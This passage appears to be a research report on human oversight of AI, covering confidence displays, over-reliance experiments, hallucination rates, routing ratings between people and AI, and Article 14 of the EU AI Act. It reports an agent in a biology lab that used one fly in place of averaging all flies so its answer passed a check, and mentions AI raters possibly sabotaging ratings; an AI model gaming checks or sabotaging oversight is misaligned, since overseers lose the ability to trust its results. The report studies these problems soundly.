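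The experiment also can't separate the effect of the level of detail from other differences between the displays. Each display used a different format, and the shading used token probabilities while the other two used stated confidence. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and were fixed in advance, so participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. The researchers deliberately kept estimates that were often overconfident, because that is what current methods produce. If a display shows high confidence next to a wrong answer, a person who trusts it will do worse. Better estimates might lead to better decisions, but this experiment can't show by how much.

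### "I'm not sure, but..."

A model can also express doubt in words. In an early experiment, "I'm Not Sure, But..." (2024), Kim and colleagues found that the phrase in the title made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that an impersonal version, which began "There is uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

Small changes in how a model words its confidence can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

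*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) used a similar task to compare languages. Bilingual participants saw a hard trivia question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and the opening words of an AI's response, but not the answer itself. From that wording, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. A confident phrase helps them only if the model uses it mostly when its answer is right.

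The models in the study were poor at matching their wording to their accuracy. The researchers prompted three models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt when answering thousands of exam questions. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases, and two Llama 3.1 models were no more accurate. The table combines GPT-4o's errors with people's reliance on strong phrases.

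| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Both (the two figures multiplied) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues conclude that the risk of over-reliance is highest in Japanese. Their calculation covers only strongly worded answers, but 59% of the phrases GPT-4o used in Japanese were hedges. Hedged answers in Japanese also carry a risk, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on them than on hedged answers in English. Readers may not take hedging as a warning where it is a normal part of polite speech, and a company that tested its phrases only in English would miss this.

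GPT-4o was also somewhat less accurate outside English, which may explain part of its higher error rate there. All three models are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones. The results about people are likely to remain true for longer. For example, people relied on plain answers, with no phrase about certainty, even more than on strongly worded ones. Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely mention their confidence unless prompted to, so in ordinary use people mostly see the kind of answer they rely on most.

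### Labels and percentages

Many people say they want to know how confident a chatbot is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They were more likely to look for information elsewhere or review the sources.

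The same paper includes interviews with eight young people, who disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the answer was an 85% match to its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked its answer. Several switched between meanings. A person who thinks the AI has already checked its answer has less reason to check it themselves, so even a well-calibrated percentage could cause over-reliance.

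Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer about gardening, physics or medicine. For example, the right answer about snake plants advised letting the soil dry out between waterings, and the wrong one advised watering every day. Some answers came with an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase.

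On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 on average, and those shown with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62. The effect didn't depend on whether the answer was right, as we should expect, because the researchers attached both kinds of indicator to both right and wrong answers, so the indicators contained no information about accuracy. The experiment shows that the indicators swayed people only slightly, but it can't show whether an indicator that reflected accuracy would help them.

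Once people learned whether the answer was right, neither the type of indicator nor whether they had seen one made a clear difference to their trust. Trust fell a little further after a high-confidence indicator than after a low-confidence one, particularly when the answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers lean towards cautious indicators. This might protect a product's reputation, but people would learn to ignore a "low confidence" label if it appeared on too many right answers.

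The participants only rated a screenshot, so the effects could be larger when people have to act on an answer. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did measure reliance. In that experiment, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more right answers. Both effects could have occurred just because the highlighting made people more suspicious of the answers in general.

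### General warnings

Chatbots often display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Because the line is the same for every answer, it can't show which ones are wrong. It could still help if it led people to check more, or to check the right things.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better. In their preregistered experiment, 116 people saw only the standard one-line warning while viewing sample conversations about health. Another 384 first read cards that each described a risk with an example of a bad answer. Some cards dealt specifically with health, and some people also received an explanation of how language models produce such errors.

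The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health lowered it more than general ones, and explaining the causes made no clear difference. But people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use AI than people who read the standard line (3.85 compared with 3.97, a difference that could be due to chance). Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how.

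People who knew more about language models did report more confidence in these decisions after reading the cards. The researchers measured this knowledge with just two questions, so the result needs repeating. Nobody had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether the lower trust made people's reliance more appropriate.

The warnings affected some uses more than others. People became less inclined to prefer AI to a web search for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but they continued to prefer AI for emotional companionship. It's unclear whether this reflects good judgment about the risks or just the fact that search results offer little companionship.

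### How often current models guess

A model that doesn't know something can also decline to answer. This is the easiest form of uncertainty to understand, and it leaves no wrong answer for the user to accept. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they do this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

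In other words, it is the share of cases without a right answer in which the model gave a wrong one. In autumn 2026, leading models differed enormously:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the figure for Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the figure for Opus in its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the figure for Argon on the test's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

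A rate of 59% means that a model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly and give no partial answers. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions, so about 80% of its answers are right. The one with a rate of 4% gives about one wrong answer and declines 29 questions, so about 99% of its answers are right. Users of the second model have far less need to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it declines most of the questions it can't answer correctly.

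LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, but still often guesses when it lacks the answer. It also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore get about 12% of the questions wrong, or more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. Its users see few wrong answers mainly because of its broad knowledge, and they might see more on obscure topics.

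Models have improved. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The rate was later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test dropped its easiest questions in October, so the newer model isn't necessarily worse.

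These rates don't show whether a model hedged its wrong answers or how people responded to them. If a model declines to answer too readily, people may stop asking it questions it can answer correctly.

### Facts, wishes and consequences

An agent can be uncertain about more than facts. In the aquarium task from the Magentic-UI experiments, where an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes, the uncertainty could have been of three kinds:

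| Uncertainty about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The price of a youth ticket | Checking the aquarium's website |
| What the user wants | Whether to use weekday or weekend prices | Asking the user |
| The effects of an action | Whether clicking "Continue" would buy the passes | A preview of the next step |

A single confidence score combines an agent's uncertainty about the facts with its uncertainty about what the user wants. If the agent is 95% sure of the price and 80% sure that the user wants weekday prices, and the two are independent, its overall confidence is 76%. A user who sees only "76%" might spend ten minutes checking the price when they could have resolved most of the doubt by saying whether they want weekday prices.

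Almost all the evidence on displays comes from factual questions whose answers someone can look up, including the medical questions, the trivia and AA-Omniscience. A model may do well on such questions and still misunderstand its task. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one person's assessment, but better factual calibration wouldn't fix that problem.

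The estimation methods also work less well when the uncertainty is about what the user wants. If an agent calculates the savings ten times and uses weekday prices every time, its answers agree 100%, even if the user plans to visit only at weekends. If it uses weekday prices six times and weekend prices four times, agreement is low, although every answer may be right for the days it assumes. Software could compare the assumptions behind the answers and, when they differ, ask the user which days they plan to visit. Experiments on agents that ask when unsure have tested the questions, but not whether showing people this kind of uncertainty helps them notice a misunderstanding.

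No experiment in this report has tested whether people make better decisions when an agent shows how sure it is about an action's effects. The closest evidence comes from the AI reviewer that made far fewer mistakes once it could see what a command had done in an isolated copy of the project. A percentage alone would probably not be enough, because the size of the possible loss also matters, as it does in the rule for when an agent should ask.

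## Giving human judges an AI assistant

A company can use a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should look at, with or without showing that confidence to anyone. AI companies pay people to rate models' answers, then use the ratings to train models and to test how safe they are. If these raters reward answers that look good but are wrong, training makes such answers more common.

Rating AI outputs gets harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. On some tasks, an AI system already rates more accurately than a typical paid human rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to keep people involved even on those tasks. People may catch errors that AI raters miss, future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without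 asking them.

A person and an AI system achieve complementarity if they do better together than either would alone. To do this, they have to make different mistakes, and someone or something has to work out which answer to use.

### Checking facts at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested two ways of combining people and AI. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

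The AI rater was a version of Gemini trained for this task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave this verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

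The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who rated them without help were right 75.1% of the time. They were recruited online and not selected for skill at fact-checking. Taking their majority vote raised accuracy to 80.6% or 84.7% (the paper gives both figures), which is still lower than the AI's.

### Routing by confidence

In the first method, the AI's verdict stands if its confidence is above a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set at 62%. People decide the other sentences by majority vote. Suppose the AI gives 33 usable verdicts on a sentence. If 19 are "accurate" and 14 are "inaccurate", its confidence is 58% and people judge the sentence. If 32 are "accurate", its confidence is 97% and no one reviews the sentence.

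The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | Errors by the AI alone | Errors with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | 1,918 | 236 | 205 |

Sending people the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on these sentences they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers chose the uncertainty threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

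The second row shows the weakness of this method. The AI was confident in more than half of its errors, so no person saw them. If every search turns up the same mistaken web page, the AI will reach the same wrong verdict in nearly all its attempts. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

Also sending people the sentences the AI was confident about would have increased the errors on those sentences from 125 to at least 200, based on people's majority votes. A company could still have people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts. About 8% of these were wrong, so a modest sample would show that there was a problem, although it would correct few of the errors.

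### Evidence without a verdict

In the second method, people get help from the AI. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of about 72 people different parts of the AI rater's output, while one group worked without it. The fullest display had the search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score, but the most successful one had only the search results and quotes.

This table covers the 280 uncertain sentences. Some groups never saw the AI's verdict, so "agreed" means only that a person's verdict matched it. The 55%, d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) are calculated from other published figures.

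| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71% | 39% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Search results and quotes | 79% | 36% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | 55% | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts mostly made them agree with it, whether or not it was right. Showing only the search results and quotes helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a quote can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Only this display produced a statistically significant improvement, raising individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%.

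People who saw only the AI's verdict and confidence score also did worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unassisted people, possibly because they had so much to read that they ignored the outputs.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two methods. People who had search results and quotes decided the sentences the AI was uncertain about by majority vote, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were on sentences where the AI was confident.

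Some of this gain probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Individually, they judged 75.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly. In a later round, experienced raters reached 74.1% without assistance, and search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still helped, reaching 90.3% with unassisted people. So there is fairly strong support for routing on this task, but the support for displaying evidence comes mainly from results with less experienced raters.

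### What 106 experiments compared

Complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Whether an AI assistant helps human judges depends on what the human-AI combination is compared with. The table gives Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse.

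| Human and AI together, compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| People alone or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people did better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI did better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Showing people an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

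Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. In one of the experiments they cite, people classified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Routing works differently because people cannot overrule the AI where it is usually right. They receive only the sentences on which they are more accurate than the AI, and human-AI combinations tended to succeed when the human was more accurate. The DeepMind result is therefore compatible with the negative average.

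Results also varied widely between experiments. Most involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In the few where people created something, such as text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

### Harder tasks, smaller gains

Two follow-up projects led by Jain tried to repeat the success on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions on subjects such as science, long documents and deception. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

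Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks closer to real oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan is safe. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The highest accuracy that routing could achieve is

share the AI gets right + share that only people get right

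which was 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. To reach it, a router would have to pick the right source every time the two disagreed. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of routing. Even when they picked the best one for each setting after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

They also tested an assistant that showed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. With this help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were right about different items:

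| | Without help | With the AI's suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

The 76% and 84% are calculated from the other published figures. With the AI's suggestions, people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so even a router that chooses well has fewer human corrections to use. On detailed unsafe plans for agents, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while on safe plans it rose. We would expect this pattern if the suggestions mainly made people more willing to approve plans.

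These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. But a second assistant, which split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues found a related pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

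All these assistants suggested answers. Neither project tested showing judges search results and quotes without a suggested answer, which worked at DeepMind, so we don't know whether that would help on other tasks.

### Making people think first

If people adopt an AI's answer too easily, a product could make them think before they see it, which designers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of this with 199 people. In one, people made their own decision and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they had to click a button to see it.

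Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The figures for when the AI was right are calculated from the other figures.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
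|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people also made less use of good suggestions. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so accepting slightly fewer of its correct suggestions cancelled most of the gain from rejecting more of its wrong ones. People may have become slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones (by a rough calculation, d′ rose from 0.2 to 0.5), but the clearer effect is that they became more sceptical (c moved from −0.5 to −0.2). They would still have done better by following every suggestion, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

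That trade may be worthwhile where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one. But people tended to do best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company might struggle to keep such a feature switched on. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

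Shi and colleagues suggest testing the decide-first design on answers where the AI is confidently wrong. These answers would be a good test because a system that routes by confidence never sends them to a person.

### Making checking cheap

Over-reliance can also be a sensible way to save effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check always reveals the right answer, checking gains an average of 0.2 cents when a right answer earns one cent, and 10 cents when it earns 50 cents. This calculation resembles the rule for when an agent should ask its user.

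The researchers tested this argument in experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its route to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following it.

On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest ones, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following the words was hard work too. Over-reliance also fell when the reward for a right answer rose from one cent to 50 cents.

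In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People were also more accurate on the largest mazes when they saw highlighted routes. This suggests they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the AI was usually right, so rejecting more of its answers at random would have lowered accuracy.

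Real explanations rarely reveal errors this clearly. The researchers gave every wrong answer a visible fault, but a language model can write a smooth justification for a false claim. In that case, stronger incentives may not help. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. People working alone did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

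The search results and quotes in the DeepMind experiment didn't save time either, as people spent longer on each sentence with them than without help. But the quotes gave people something specific to check, and they weren't shown a verdict they could copy.

### Sources and contradictions

A chatbot can offer similar help by linking to its sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that people relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when sources were given, which suggests that sources helped them tell the two apart. Inconsistencies in an answer can also be a useful warning. They made people in the same experiments rely less on wrong answers, so designers should be wary of editing them out to make an answer read better.

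Sources help only if they support the claim and people can open them. In the saved chats that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers that users replied to mentioned research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Some chatbots display sources separately from the text, so the real gap is probably smaller.

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer but has no source to check may just ask the chatbot again. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people as they worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated over a wrong answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the error.

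## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: oversight as a legal duty

Anthropic, Microsoft and Google chose for themselves how people would oversee their systems, but European Union law will soon limit that choice for some uses. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, and its Article 14 sets out what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 comes close to a legal definition of good oversight, but critics doubt that people can do what it requires.

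### Which systems Article 14 covers

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it has a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or evaluating students. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

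Whether a system counts as high-risk doesn't depend on how autonomous it is. A system that ranks job applicants is usually high-risk, whether it's a simple program or an agent. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it could delete a company's database. Article 14 wouldn't apply directly to a test car like Uber's, because cars come under separate vehicle laws.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

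The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hiring tool, the provider would typically be a software company and the deployer an employer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as amended up to July 2026) requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could add a button that reopens a rejected application, or specify that the employer have a second recruiter read every tenth rejected application.

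Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each one raises questions for the designer of a hiring tool:

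| The overseer must be able to | Questions for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | For which jobs has the provider measured the tool's errors? Would a recruiter notice if it began rejecting far more women than last month? |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Does the recruiter read the application before or after seeing the tool's score? |
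| Interpret the output correctly | Is a score of 82 a rank, a match with the job advert or a predicted chance of success? |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Is it as easy to reinstate a rejected applicant as to confirm the rejection? |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | If the recruiter stops the tool, do unread applications stay in the queue, and have any rejection emails already gone out? |

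Only two of these abilities, understanding the system and interpreting its output, directly help a recruiter tell good rankings from bad ones. Overriding and stopping the system let the recruiter act on a judgment already made. Awareness of automation bias may just make them more suspicious of every ranking. A provider that met the awareness requirement with a warning on the login page would probably achieve little, judging by Zhou and colleagues' experiment with warning cards.

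### Two people for biometric identifications

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each person confirms 90% of true matches and 30% of false ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm

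0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of true matches

0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of false matches

So the pair accepts far fewer false matches but also misses more true ones. Part of this is a shift towards rejection, but sensitivity (d′) also rises, from about 1.8 to 2.2. The gain depends on the two people making different mistakes. If they look at the same blurred image beside the same high match score, they may both be fooled, and in the worst case the second person adds nothing. The word "separately" in the rule is therefore important, and a system that showed the second person the first one's verdict would undermine it.

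A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or detention.

### When the duties begin

The oversight duties for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026, days before the deadline. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

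| System | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a whole type and model of system, so a company that lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool by November 2027 could keep selling the same version to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

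This might give some companies a reason to put off improvements. But a tool built on a frequently updated language model could lose its exemption quickly, depending on which updates count as significant.

The same amendment softened a more general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. Article 26's requirement for competent, trained overseers is stricter, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

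### The missing standard

Article 14 leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but those that do are presumed to meet the requirements the standards cover.

To speed up their work on AI, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on a standard if an earlier consultation had a positive result, and to deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary.

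The standard on quality management has since become applicable, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. But in September 2026, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, as under development. Companies now designing hiring tools therefore have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means.

### The case against oversight rules

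Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like this can make matters worse. Of the 41 policies Green examined, some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise that a person may depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concludes from earlier research that people mostly can't.

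If Green is right, overseers miss errors, and their presence can also help an agency adopt a faulty system that it couldn't otherwise have justified. The agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person reviews every decision. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the reviewer, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

Green wrote about government algorithms and discussed the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which was less specific about the duties of deployers. Later experiments on permission prompts, web agents and coding agents mostly support Green's view of what people can do. But the people in Yan's experiment could tell an assistant's overreach from its necessary actions fairly well, so the result depends on the task and on what the overseer sees. Green's argument is also weaker where a system would be acceptable without oversight, because then the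 reviewer isn't being used to excuse its faults.

People may also want oversight for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, considers accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. A rejected applicant may reasonably want someone to hear their objection and answer for the decision. This only works if the person hearing the objection can change the outcome, and it doesn't guarantee that the original decision was fair.

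### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) and give more of its design in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

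The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each added up sets of numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left gender and nationality out.

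Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. People with the generic AI were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair AI were told that relying on it would not.

| AI support | People | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
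| Fair AI | 474 | No longer favoured women | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI strongly favoured men, and its users ended up favouring men too, despite the warning. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. German professionals also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian professionals preferred Italian ones. These preferences influenced choices about equally with and without AI.

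Yet these people didn't rely heavily on the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of the automation bias that Article 14 warns about. A general warning against over-reliance might have made these people ignore useful advice even more often, and it's unclear whether the warning would have removed the bias they picked up from the advice they did follow.

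The incentives may explain part of the result. The professionals earned money for choosing applicants who performed well, not for choosing fairly. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and they weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. An overseer who sees that a recommendation is discriminatory may still accept it because it seems good for the company, and a better display wouldn't change the overseer's intentions.

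The experiment doesn't test everything the AI Act requires. The professionals made a few artificial choices, with no feedback and no guidance on when to override the AI, and those interviewed asked for both. Trained overseers whose job was to prevent discrimination might do better. But the results undermine the assumption that experienced professionals will correct a biased system because they make the final decision.

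### Discrimination is hard to see one case at a time

Even a trained, well-intentioned recruiter may be unable to see discrimination in individual decisions. Suppose 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and a tool puts forward 150 of the men but only 100 of the women. If it had selected women at the same rate as men, 50 more women would have gone through. Those 50 are among the 400 women it rejected, and each rejection may look reasonable because the tool rejected most of the men too.

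Comparing the totals makes the difference obvious, so Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the results of decisions that people and AI make together, as well as testing the AI. They also suggest letting overseers record why they overrode a recommendation and giving them data on their performance and biases. An employer could then find out whether its recruiters were correcting the tool's bias or adding their own.

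### What the biology laboratory needed

Monitoring totals can also miss errors, because a system may reach an acceptable result by a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes scientists who encountered this problem while testing AI agents in a computational biology laboratory.

One task was to find out whether fruit flies moved differently when a light was on. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

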